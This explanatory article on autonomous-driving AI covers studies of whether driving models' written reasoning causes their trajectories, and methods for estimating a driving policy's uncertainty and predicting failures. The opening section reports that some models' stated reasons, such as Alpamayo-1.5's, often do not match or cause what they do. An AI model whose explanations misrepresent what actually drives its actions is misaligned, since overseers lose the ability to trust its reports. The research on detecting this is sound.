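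In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models designed so that their reasoning could influence the trajectory. They kept the images the same and edited the model's reasoning, for instance by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any new wording might change the output a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They compared the remaining change with the effect of blanking the cameras.

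They also checked whether each model's unedited statements about moving left or right matched the side on which its trajectory ended:

| Model | Effect of deleting the reasoning | Effect of rewriting the decision | Direction matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7% | About 0% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

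Each effect is a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION drove in scenes from one dataset and the two Alpamayo models drove in scenes from another, so small differences between the pairs mean little.

AutoVLA's statements predicted its direction 93% of the time, but deleting the text changed the trajectory more than rewriting the decision did. The text and the trajectory probably agreed mainly because both came from the same images and instructions. An engineer could use such statements to predict ordinary turns, but would have little reason to trust them in unfamiliar situations, where the text and the trajectory might no longer agree.

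Alpamayo-1.5 had the opposite problem. Rewriting its decision changed the trajectory more than in any other model, but its stated direction matched the trajectory in only 46% of cases, no better than a coin toss. The measure may explain part of this mismatch, because a car that nudges left around a parked truck can end up back in the middle of its lane, or further right if the road bends.

Edited text should sometimes have little effect on the driving. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone inserts "the path ahead is clear", the car should still stop. But the weak effect does mean that the written reason is only a small part of what produces the trajectory, and reading it is a poor substitute for testing the model.

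Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase the object that a model had given as the reason for its maneuver. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object in any of the cases they examined, so the text did respond to the scene. But the trajectory did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason to nudge right. With the truck erased, it gave another vehicle as its reason to nudge left, but its trajectory barely changed.

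Good answers to questions about causes don't guarantee good driving decisions either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones on 7,285 questions about real scenes. Some asked whether the car would behave differently without a particular object. For example, a green light may matter now, a pedestrian beside the road could matter in a moment, and a parked van may not matter at all. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below chance.

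They also asked models to plan for altered scenes, such as one in which the light had been red. Across the models, accuracy on the questions had no statistically significant relationship with the accuracy of the trajectories planned for these altered scenes. Many models overreacted to the change or barely changed their plans. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the reference trajectories were computer-generated. Still, neither a sensible answer nor an accurate trajectory in the original scene was good evidence that a model would respond correctly when the scene changed.

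### Is opacity itself a safety defect?

Julie Shah, one of the senior researchers on the CW-Net study, told MIT News that technologies whose behaviour people can't predict are "a shaky and unsafe foundation for their use". The cyclist test supports this view. The car stopped every time, but the driver didn't know that it was relying on safeguards to do so. If an engineer had later relaxed those safeguards because the car always stopped, the next cyclist might have been hit. Tomov expects that regulators' demands for transparency could eventually lead them to require explanations like CW-Net's, though Motional has an interest in the method because it helped develop it.

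The opposing view is that safety depends on what the car does, so measured performance should decide whether it is fit for the road. A car that seldom crashes is safer than one that crashes often, even if engineers can explain every crash. Explanations can also create false confidence, as the fourth CW-Net test suggests. Engineers could have found the cyclist fault without concepts by recording how often the safeguards overrode the planner, which measures the performance of the planner instead of the whole car.

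Much of this disagreement depends on how closely future driving will resemble the tests. If the roads, traffic and software stay the same, a long record of safe driving is strong evidence, and it doesn't matter much whether anyone can interpret the weights. When something changes, the record becomes less relevant, and engineers need to know what the good results depended on. Even an imperfect explanation can then help by suggesting what to test next. Once the display had given the team a reason to doubt the driver's theory, removing the cone was an easy test.

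Present methods for looking inside the network are not reliable enough to replace performance tests. CW-Net's concepts produce many false alarms, heat maps can miss causes that act together, and written reasons may have little to do with the trajectory. Opacity is a safety problem mainly because it makes faults harder to find and repair, but it isn't evidence that a particular policy has any.

### Readable but uncertain, opaque but reliable

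A policy can be completely transparent and still have high model uncertainty. Suppose a truck uses a table that lists, for each distance to the nearest crossing car, the share of past crossings that ended in a collision. The truck goes whenever that share is below 5%. Anyone can read the table and see why the truck goes or waits. But if an entry is based on only two crossings, both safe, it shows zero risk. If the true risk is 10%, two crossings would both end safely 81% of the time, so the truck may well go when it should wait.

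An opaque policy can also be reliable. A network that controls a slow shuttle in a closed depot might receive only three measurements, each with 20 possible values. Engineers could run all 8,000 combinations and check the network's action in each one without understanding its weights. If the depot and the shuttle match the tests, little doubt remains about the policy. On public roads, engineers can't test every combination, so they have to judge how well the tested ones represent the rest.

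Looking inside a network doesn't reveal how likely it is to be wrong. CW-Net's percentages are scores for concepts, and none of them is the probability that the chosen trajectory is unsafe. During the cyclist tests, the display showed less than 1% for "close to cyclist", and the driver had to recognize that low score as the warning.

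## How can a driving policy estimate its own uncertainty?

A single network's output can't show how much it depended on chance events in training, but comparing several trained networks can. If ten networks that learned from slightly different records all value "go" at about 6, the estimate is at least stable. If their values range from −5 to 12, the truck has little reason to act on any of them. Most methods for estimating model uncertainty similarly obtain several answers for the same situation and measure how far apart they are. Distributional learning instead addresses environmental uncertainty by predicting the whole spread of returns that an action could bring.

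### Training on resampled data

Statisticians use the *bootstrap* to measure how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, at random and with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the original records and repeats others. They do this many times and compare the resulting estimates. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to deep Q-networks to improve exploration rather than safety. One of several networks, picked at random, controls each training episode from start to finish, so different episodes try different strategies.

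Hoel and colleagues train ten networks for their truck in this way. Each network starts from its own random weights. After every simulated second, the program adds the new record to each network's memory with a probability of one half, and each network trains only on its own memory. Once training ends, the truck takes the action with the highest average value, and the variance between the networks measures the model uncertainty:

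Q̄(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ Qₖ(s, a)

U(s, a) = (1/K) Σₖ (Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²

Here K is the number of networks. U is the between-networks term in the law of total variance.

Resampling makes the networks differ mostly where there are few records. Suppose training produced only four records of a certain kind of near miss. Each network has a 1 in 16 chance of keeping none of them, so there is a 48% chance that at least one of the ten never trained on that kind of near miss. With 40 records, that chance falls to about 1 in 100 billion.

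Each network also computes its targets from an older copy of itself, so that disagreement spreads backwards to earlier states. Suppose three networks value the next state at 4, 6 and 8, and the action that leads there earns no reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, they learn to value that action at 3.8, 5.7 and 7.6. If they trained towards the average instead, all three would learn 5.7. The disagreement would then appear only once the truck had reached the uncertain situation, when it might be too late to brake.

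Resampling may not always be necessary, because random starting weights already make the networks differ. When Osband and colleagues varied the share of records that each network received, Atari scores hardly changed, so they gave every network all the data. But game scores don't measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a driving study, also relies on random starting weights alone, though it notes that resampling might strengthen the uncertainty signal. Outside reinforcement learning, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as a simple way to estimate the uncertainty of predictions.

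### Fixed random priors

Several networks can still make the same mistake in a situation that was missing from their training data. For example, if a simulator never gave a reward, every network might learn to output zero everywhere, including in states outside the data. The variance between their outputs in those states would then be close to zero when it should be high.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by pairing each network with a second one, the *prior*, whose random weights never change:

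Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts only f, the trainable network, until the sum fits the data. The constant β sets how strongly the prior p counts. Where there is plenty of data, f learns to cancel the prior. Elsewhere it has had no chance to, and the random differences between the priors show up in the sum. With two networks, the values of "go" might look like this:

| | Scaled prior | Trainable part | Value of "go" |
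|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar crossing, network 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Familiar crossing, network 2 | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar crossing, network 1 | −4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Unfamiliar crossing, network 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The average is 6 in both situations, so only the spread gives a warning.

Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure gives exactly the spread that probability theory prescribes if suitable noise is added to the data. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the developer has to choose β. If β is too small, the networks' predictions stay close together even in unfamiliar situations, while a β that is too large makes the prior hard for the trainable part to cancel in familiar ones. The right value also depends on the size of the rewards.

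### Dropout at run time

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run the same input through the network T times, with different units missing each time. If yₜ is the output of pass t, then:

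mean = (1/T) Σₜ yₜ

variance = (1/T) Σₜ yₜ² − mean² + c

The constant c stands for noise in the data and is the same for every input, so only the differences between passes can distinguish a familiar situation from an unfamiliar one.

This method is the easiest to add. It works with any network that already uses dropout in training, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani tested it on records of atmospheric carbon dioxide, asking networks to predict values far beyond the period in the data. An ordinary network predicted an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the average prediction was just as absurd, but the predictions varied widely from pass to pass.

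The drawback is that the developer usually sets the dropout rate in advance, so the amount of randomness does not depend on how much data the network has seen. Osband and colleagues proved in 2018 that copying every training record a thousand times would leave the spread unchanged. They call the example somewhat contrived, and later versions of dropout adjust the rate to the data. But in 2016 they had also failed to get useful estimates from dropout on a small curve-fitting task, while resampled networks gave reasonable ones. They were promoting a rival method, so these tests aren't neutral.

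Dropout can also make the driving worse. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) added it to a self-play policy and kept the rest of the training scheme the same. The driving score, which combines reaching the goal with avoiding collisions, fell from 99.29% to 98.50%.

### Predicting the whole spread of returns

An ordinary value network predicts only the average return of an action, while a *distributional* network predicts how the returns vary. One way to describe this variation is with *quantiles*; the 0.1 quantile, for example, is the return that the worst 10% of outcomes do not exceed. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a network that takes the quantile level τ, a number between 0 and 1, as an extra input and outputs the corresponding return, Z_τ(s, a). A single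 network can therefore describe the whole distribution.

Training resembles that of an ordinary value network, but compares quantiles instead of averages:

δ = r + γ Z_τ′(s′, a*) − Z_τ(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state, a* is the best action there, and τ′ is another random quantile level. The program weights the error by τ if the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ if it is too high. For the 0.1 quantile, an estimate that is too high counts nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. This pushes the estimate down until only about 10% of outcomes fall below it. Averaging Z_τ over all levels gives the ordinary value Q, and the variance of Z_τ across levels measures environmental uncertainty.

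With the whole distribution available, the truck can choose actions by their bad outcomes instead of their average. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α Z_τ dτ

Suppose "go" has a 10% chance of a collision, worth −10, and otherwise earns 10, while a slow approach always earns 7:

| Share of outcomes considered | "Go" | Slow approach | Choice |
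|---|---|---|---|
| All (α = 1) | 8 | 7 | Go |
| Worst half (α = 0.5) | 6 | 7 | Slow approach |
| Worst quarter (α = 0.25) | 2 | 7 | Slow approach |
| Worst tenth (α = 0.1) | −10 | 7 | Slow approach |

The spread that a distributional network predicts is a poor guide to whether the network has had enough training. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has landed equally often on heads and tails. With more tosses, beliefs about the chance of heads narrow towards one half, but the distribution the network learns does not narrow, because each toss still lands on either heads or tails.

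The predicted spread can also be wrong. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) audited distributional networks in three small arcade games. Prasad selected states in which a network predicted that its two best actions differed in risk and not just in average return, then restarted the game from each state 2,000 times per action and compared the real returns with the prediction. For one common type of network, the restarts contradicted 66–84% of the strongest predictions, depending on the game, and did not confirm the predicted difference in any of the 735 states. Shuffling the predictions among the states produced about as many contradictions. Training several networks did not fix the problem.

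The same audit confirmed every real difference in risk in a test corridor, where each step offered either a fixed reward or a gamble on a coin toss. So the networks could learn about risk when it was clear and depended on the action. In the arcade games, the two best actions seldom differed much in risk, so the predicted differences were mostly noise. A blind junction is probably more like the corridor, because driving on carries a danger that stopping avoids. On an open road, a similar network might predict differences in risk that don't exist.

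### The entropy split for action probabilities

A policy trained by PPO outputs action probabilities, so its developer can't simply take the variance of its values. The usual measure is *entropy*, which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

With several networks, or several dropout passes, the developer can calculate how much of the entropy comes from disagreement:

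I = H((1/K) Σₖ πₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(πₖ)

The first term is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the second is the average entropy of the individual networks. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives this as the standard approximation for ensembles and credits the split to Depeweg and colleagues, among others. The difference, I, is called *mutual information*. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much uncertainty would fall if the right weights were known.

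Suppose ten networks choose between "stop" and "go". In one situation, all ten give "go" a probability of 50%. In another, five give it 95% and five give it 5%. With logarithms to base 2:

| Situation | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five at 95%, five at 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The averaged policy is 50% "go" in both cases, but the networks disagree only in the second.

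The second term, average entropy, does not measure danger on the road, since ten networks may all split their probability evenly when stopping and going are equally safe. The difference between the two terms can miss uncertainty about outcomes, because all ten networks can choose "stop" with near certainty while differing in their predictions of whether stopping will prevent a collision.

Marvi and colleagues cover that gap by adding a second measure. Their network estimates the value of each situation and the probabilities of 91 combinations of steering and acceleration. They run it five times with dropout on, calculate the difference I for the actions, and add the standard deviation of the five value estimates. The sum is convenient but somewhat arbitrary, because the scale of the rewards affects only the value part. Multiplying every reward by ten would make that part about ten times larger,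 while the action part cannot exceed log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms.

Marvi and colleagues use the estimate only in training. Half the simulated cars earn extra reward for making the three cars nearest to them more uncertain, which leads them into situations that the policy handles poorly. The resulting policy scored 99.41% on scenes from Waymo's recordings, compared with 99.29% for ordinary self-play. On nuPlan, which neither policy had trained on, it scored 99.12%, compared with 97.97% for self-play. The finished policy runs once per decision and produces no uncertainty estimate while driving.

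### Ensemble Quantile Networks

In 2021, Hoel and colleagues combined resampling, fixed priors and quantile learning in a method called Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN). Each network predicts a distribution of returns with its own prior added:

Zₖ,τ(s, a) = fₖ,τ(s, a) + β pₖ,τ(s, a)

The method developed from a simpler one for motorway driving. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten networks with priors to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer in simulation. They divided the standard deviation of each action's ten values by their mean and ruled out any action whose ratio was too high. If no action was left, the truck stayed in its lane and braked hard. The ratio suits a motorway, where almost every second of normal driving earns a positive reward. It would be less suitable at the junction,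 because a value close to zero there can make the ratio very large.

EQN uses variances instead, with one test for each kind of uncertainty:

Environmental uncertainty: Var_τ(Eₖ[Zₖ,τ(s, a)]) < σₐ²

Model uncertainty: Varₖ(E_τ[Zₖ,τ(s, a)]) < σₑ²

The environmental test averages the ten networks at each quantile and measures the spread across the quantiles. The model test averages each network's quantiles and measures the spread across the networks. If an action passes both tests, the truck follows the policy. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses "stop".

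This handover does not happen if the truck can no longer stop before the junction. The truck then follows the learned policy even when the action fails a test, because always stopping could leave it standing in front of crossing traffic. It brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared, so from 15 metres per second it needs at least 37.5 metres to stop. At that speed, a warning within 37.5 metres of the junction comes too late to change what the truck does.

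EQN's two variances don't always add up to the total variance. In the earlier example, where half of the ten networks predict a safe crossing and half a 20% chance of collision, the law of total variance gives 32 for environmental uncertainty and 4 for model uncertainty. EQN's tests give 16 and 4, because they average the networks' predictions before computing the environmental variance, which hides some of the spread. The thresholds σₐ and σₑ therefore apply only to EQN's formulas, and they also depend on the size of the rewards. A developer can adjust them after training, whereas changing α requires new training.

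### Results in sparse and dense traffic

Hoel and colleagues trained every policy from five random seeds and tested them all on the same 1,000 crossings, which had not appeared in training. The crossing cars again ignored the 12-metre truck, so the collision rates can be used to compare policies but not to estimate what would happen on a real road.

In sparse traffic, the researchers tested quantile learning with a single network. When the policy maximized the average return, the truck collided in 10.8% of crossings, almost the same rate as with the standard value network. When it maximized the average of the worst half of outcomes, collisions fell to 0.1%, but the average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds because the truck slowed down before the hidden area so that it could stop if a car appeared. In one situation where only the version that maximized the average return crashed,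 both versions had predicted a small chance of a negative return, but the cautious version gave that chance more weight.

In dense traffic, cars arrived five times as often and the obstacles stood further from the junction:

| Policy | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard value network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantile learning, one network | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ten networks with priors | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
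| EQN without tests | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, environmental test (σₐ = 1.5) | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, stricter environmental test (σₐ = 1.0) | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, both tests (σₐ = 1.5, σₑ = 1.0) | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The environmental test can flag a risky action even when that action has the highest average value. In one case, a car approached slowly because the car in front of it had just turned off. A quantile network predicted that the second car would probably turn too, and gave "go" the highest average value. It also predicted a small chance of a collision, so the variance of the returns was 12.0. The second car drove straight on. Any threshold σₐ² below 12.0 would have made the truck wait.

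Adding the model test removed the last 0.3% of collisions and added 1.7 seconds per crossing. Tightening the environmental test also removed them, but added 23.9 seconds. This suggests that some of the remaining collisions came from situations that were rare in training, which is also Hoel and colleagues' explanation.

A policy that crosses 1,000 times without a collision could still have a true collision rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The policies from the five training runs were tested on the same crossings, so they add less evidence than 5,000 separate crossings would. Hoel and colleagues also compared the thresholds on those crossings, so a developer who picked the best combination from the table would need new crossings to confirm it.

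### Faster cars than in training

To test the method outside the training distribution, Hoel and colleagues made the crossing cars faster. In training, each car had a desired speed between 10 and 15 metres per second. For the tests, they raised the upper limit in steps to 25. The truck started close to the junction, at 7 metres per second and with a clear view, so that hidden cars could not affect the result.

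Without the model-uncertainty test, collisions rose sharply as the cars became faster. With a strict enough threshold, collisions stayed close to zero, but in more runs the truck failed to cross within the 100-second limit. In one example, a car approached at 23 metres per second. The ensemble's average value was highest for "go", and the truck collided with the car. With the test, the truck stopped and the car passed.

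The test made the truck wait instead of colliding, but did not make it better at crossing fast traffic. Waiting is a good alternative at a stop line but might not be in the middle of a motorway. The situation was also only mildly unfamiliar to the network, because speed was already one of its inputs and only the value fell outside the training range.

The quality of the warning depended on the priors and the number of networks. Without priors, the ensemble still drove reasonably in familiar dense traffic, colliding in 3.0% of crossings. But if β was too small, the networks' values for fast cars were too similar for the test to flag those cars. More networks made the estimate more accurate. Both settings had only a modest effect on driving in familiar traffic, so ordinary test drives would not reveal a poor choice of either.

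### What the estimates cost

Hoel and colleagues trained all their policies on a standard desktop computer:

| Method | Training time | Networks to run per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard value network | 12 hours | 1 |
| Quantile learning | 24 hours | 1 |
| Ten networks with priors | 72 hours | 20 |
| EQN | 96 hours | 20 |

The 20 networks are ten trainable ones and their ten fixed priors. Training EQN took eight times as long as training the standard network, even though the ten members trained in parallel. All the methods needed about the same amount of simulated driving, so the extra time was spent on computation. Hoel and colleagues had not tried to optimize their code and expected that training times could fall considerably.

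Ensembles are easy to use with small networks that decide once a second, but harder to use with large-scale self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy took almost ten days to train on eight graphics processors, and an ensemble of ten separate policies would need ten times that computation.

Sharing most of the network takes less computation. Osband and colleagues used a common body to process the game image and split only the last part into ten *heads*, each with its own estimates. Their program ran only about 20% slower than a standard deep Q-network. But the heads are less diverse because they all depend on the same internal features. If those features don't represent an unusual obstacle, it can't affect any head's estimates.

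### Later versions of the method

Researchers were still building on this combination in 2026. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use five networks with resampled data, fixed priors and quantile learning to control a simulated car's steering and acceleration at junctions without traffic lights. They measure disagreement only about the worst quarter of outcomes:

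σₑ = √Varₙ(CVaR₀.₂₅(Zₙ))

Here Zₙ is the return distribution that network n predicts. This estimate is more sensitive to rare disasters than one based on average returns. Suppose again that half the networks predict a safe crossing and half predict a 20% chance of collision. The two groups' average returns are 10 and 6, so the standard deviation across networks is 2. Their averages over the worst quarter of outcomes are 10 and −6, so the standard deviation is 8.

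Li and colleagues train all five networks towards the average of their older copies, rather than training each towards its own older copy. By the argument for separate targets, this should carry less disagreement back to earlier states, so the estimate relies more on the priors and on the records that each network lacks. They also add the variances for environmental and model uncertainty, and use the total to adjust how strictly a safety filter corrects the car's steering and acceleration, instead of using a single threshold for handing over control.

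The car completed 92.3% of random routes through the junction, compared with 75.4% for a standard reinforcement learning method. It had collisions or other serious violations on 4.5% of routes, compared with 21.1% for the standard method. On left turns through denser traffic, these violation rates rose to 7.9% for the car and 35.3% for the standard method. The standard method had no safety filter, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty estimate.

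*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a policy that drives from camera and lidar data. Several quantile heads share one encoder, which limits the extra computation. During training, a rule-based driver takes over for a few steps whenever either kind of uncertainty is high. The researchers compare each estimate with a percentile of recent ones. They argue that a fixed threshold is impractical because the typical size of the estimates is not known in advance and changes as the policy learns.

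With the best settings, this training raised the success rate at new junctions in fairly dense traffic from 67% to about 74%. Abouelazm and colleagues then added a run-time test of environmental uncertainty, which slowed the car to a stop whenever the predicted spread of returns exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a set of validation drives. Success rose to 76%, but this gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

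An uncertainty threshold is easier to choose as a percentile than as a variance, but a percentile sets how often the alarm sounds, not how much danger an alarm indicates. In traffic like that of the validation drives, a threshold at the 90th percentile stops the car at about one decision in ten, however well the policy drives.

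## Do uncertainty estimates predict failures?

Uncertainty estimates do predict failures on average. In the most favourable driving result so far, cars failed about fifteen times as often when the policy was most uncertain as when it was least uncertain. But most alarms based on that estimate would be false, and other estimators have done poorly in unfamiliar situations, where a warning matters most.

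### Failure rates in familiar traffic

Marvi and colleagues ran their trained self-play policy on 10,000 Waymo maps kept out of training. The policy drove every car, and the runs produced 113,000 records, one for each car in each run. They used dropout to estimate the uncertainty in each record and sorted the records into ten equal groups. In the least uncertain group, 1.01% of cars collided, left the road or did not finish. This failure rate rose with each group and reached 14.96% in the most uncertain one.

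They also converted the uncertainty into a probability of failure by fitting a simple curve to 1,000 training maps. On the held-out maps, the expected calibration error was 0.014. This is the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |predicted rate in group b − observed rate in group b|

Each group b contains n_b records with similar predictions, and N is the total number of records. An average gap of 1.4 percentage points is large when only about 2.4–3.6% of all cars failed. A forecast that gave every car the average risk could have a calibration error of zero and still be useless as a warning. The rise from 1% to 15% is therefore better evidence than the calibration error that the estimates predict failures.

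The conditions were also favourable, because the held-out maps came from the same dataset as the training maps and the other cars were copies of the policy. Marvi and colleagues also tested the policy's driving on nuPlan and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic, but they report calibration only for Waymo. The policy failed to reach its goal without a collision in 0.59% of runs on Waymo and 17.61% on Argoverse 2. Part of that difference arises because the other cars in the Argoverse 2 test replay recordings and can't react. Still, the fitted curve would stay accurate there only if the estimated uncertainty rose enough to predict about thirty times as many failures.

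These results also don't show how often an alarm based on uncertainty would sound in time for the car to brake. Each record covers a whole run, so the uncertainty may have risen only after the car made its mistake.

### Counting false alarms

If an alarm sounded for the most uncertain tenth of 10,000 cars, about 150 of the 1,000 alarms would be correct and 850 would be false, or about 5.7 false alarms for each correct one.

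The alarm would also miss roughly 38% to 58% of failures. Across the Waymo tests, 2.25% of cars collided, 1.13% left the road and 0.20% did not finish. If no car failed in more than one way, 358 of the 10,000 cars failed, and 208 of them (58%) were outside the most uncertain tenth. If some cars failed in several ways, the total was lower, but each of the other nine tenths had a failure rate of at least 1.01%, so at least 91 failures, or 38% of the total, were still outside the top tenth. The range is approximate because the overall rates are averages over four training runs.

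The number of false alarms also depends on how often the policy fails:

false alarms per correct alarm = a / (r × p) − 1

Here a is the share of cars that set off the alarm, r is the share of failures that the alarm catches, and p is the failure rate. Suppose the alarm always sounds for 10% of cars and catches half of the failures:

| Failure rate | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7 |
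| 0.3% | 66 |
| 0.01% | About 2,000 |

As the policy drives better, a larger share of its alarms are false. At a failure rate of 0.01%, keeping the ratio at 5.7 false alarms for each correct one would mean that the alarm could sound for only one car in 3,000 while still catching half of the failures.

Some researchers accept many false alarms because a missed failure can be so costly. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which tested ensembles and dropout as failure alarms, uses a score that gives more weight to recall (the share of failures caught) than to precision (the share of alarms that are correct):

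F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

An alarm with 15% precision and 50% recall scores 0.41 on this measure, compared with 0.23 on the usual version, which weights the two equally. Weighting recall more heavily makes sense when a false alarm takes an engineer a minute to review, but less so if every alarm stops the car in traffic.

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty alarm that stops the car in the CARLA simulator. Their planner learned by imitation and proposed 128 trajectories at a time. They estimated uncertainty from the variance of the planned speeds, which mixes model and environmental uncertainty. The car braked whenever this variance exceeded a threshold.

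On one benchmark, collisions with other vehicles fell from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more runs timed out and the overall score did not improve. On an easier benchmark, the score rose by 1.7%.

### Warnings in unfamiliar situations

A new city or the first snowfall is a harder test of an uncertainty estimate, because training included neither. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) used real driving recordings in which two cities and several kinds of bad weather appeared only in the test data. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for guessing.

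Uncertainty estimates from two kinds of imitation-learned planner reached only 51–53%, and ensembles of five networks did no better than single networks. De Vita and colleagues' own method reached 71%. They trained an extra decoder to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half, then measured how sensitive the prediction error was to small changes in the decoder's internal values. The prediction error alone reached only 51%.

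However, an uncertainty estimate that detects a new city does not necessarily predict failures, because a policy may drive well in a city it has never encountered. In that case, a low estimate would be correct. De Vita and colleagues also tested their score on a deep Q-network in a simple traffic simulator, where it gave better early warning of collisions than the similar methods they compared it with.

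Reinforcement learning researchers have tested detectors more systematically outside driving. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used a deep Q-network that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault partway through the flights, such as noisy sensors, delayed observations and a stuck engine control, and measured how well eight detectors detected them. One detector used the disagreement among an ensemble of networks that predict the next state. Hoel and colleagues' ensemble predicts returns instead, so the comparison with driving is indirect.

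The ensemble reached an average AUROC of 72%. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty moments would also have flagged 64% of the normal ones. With its standard threshold, the first alarm came an average of 132 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. Another detector, which compared the predicted next state with the actual one, reached an AUROC of 87%, with false alarms at 38% of normal moments, but its very high standard threshold delayed the first alarm to 272 steps.

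On flights without any fault, ensemble disagreement was higher late in the flight than early on in about 67% of comparisons. Because of this drift, a test that compares scores before and after a fault can make a detector appear to work even if it doesn't respond to faults. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty flight with a normal one at the same point in the flight.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the tests to six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. On four of the faults, ensemble disagreement reached 86%, while two detectors that checked predictions against what happened next reached 92% and 96%.

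The ensemble is at a disadvantage because its disagreement depends on the current state and action, not on what happens afterwards. If a truck's brakes weaken, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction of how quickly it will slow down. Comparing the prediction with the truck's actual speed reveals the fault only once the truck has started to brake, which can improve later decisions but is too late to warn about the first one.

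### Agreement without knowledge

Networks can also agree completely when they all lack the same information. Robin Young proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an artificial example that is easy to adapt to traffic.

In a hypothetical simulator with many towns, fast drivers yield to the truck 90% of the time in half the towns and 10% of the time in the other half. Slow drivers yield half the time everywhere. The truck enters a new town and detects only slow cars before it meets its first fast one. However many slow cars it has detected, their behavior doesn't indicate which kind of town it is in, so the best estimate of the chance that the fast car will yield is 50%.

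The uncertainty about the town is epistemic, because the truck would have much less doubt if it knew the town. It equals the entropy of the 50% prediction minus the entropy that would remain if the truck knew the town, which is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 in natural logarithms. Seeing more slow cars would not change this figure, but seeing ten fast cars would reduce it by more than 98%. If fast drivers always yielded in one kind of town and never in the other, a single fast car would show the truck which kind it was in.

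An ensemble trained across all these towns would give no sign of the problem. Every network gets the best training score by predicting 50%, so with enough training they all do. Young trained eight small networks on an equivalent problem. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The result looks like case A, where all ten networks gave similar estimates of the risk from a hidden car and more training could not reduce it. A calibration check would not reveal the problem either, because fast cars yield half the time on average across the towns.

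The remedy is different data rather than more of the same kind. If the truck occasionally meets fast cars, it will eventually learn about them, but perhaps very slowly. If one car in a million is fast, the truck needs on the order of a million observations before it learns much.

Hoel and colleagues' ten networks learned in another way, from records of a single environment. In that setting, disagreement may depend heavily on the networks' random starting weights. For a linear model with more weights than training records, Young proves that:

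variance between networks = α² × ‖Px‖²

Here α is the typical size of the starting weights, x is the input, and Px is the part of the input that the training records don't constrain. Doubling α quadruples the variance, even with the same data and task. The variance therefore isn't an absolute measure of uncertainty, and a threshold chosen for one ensemble may be wrong for another.

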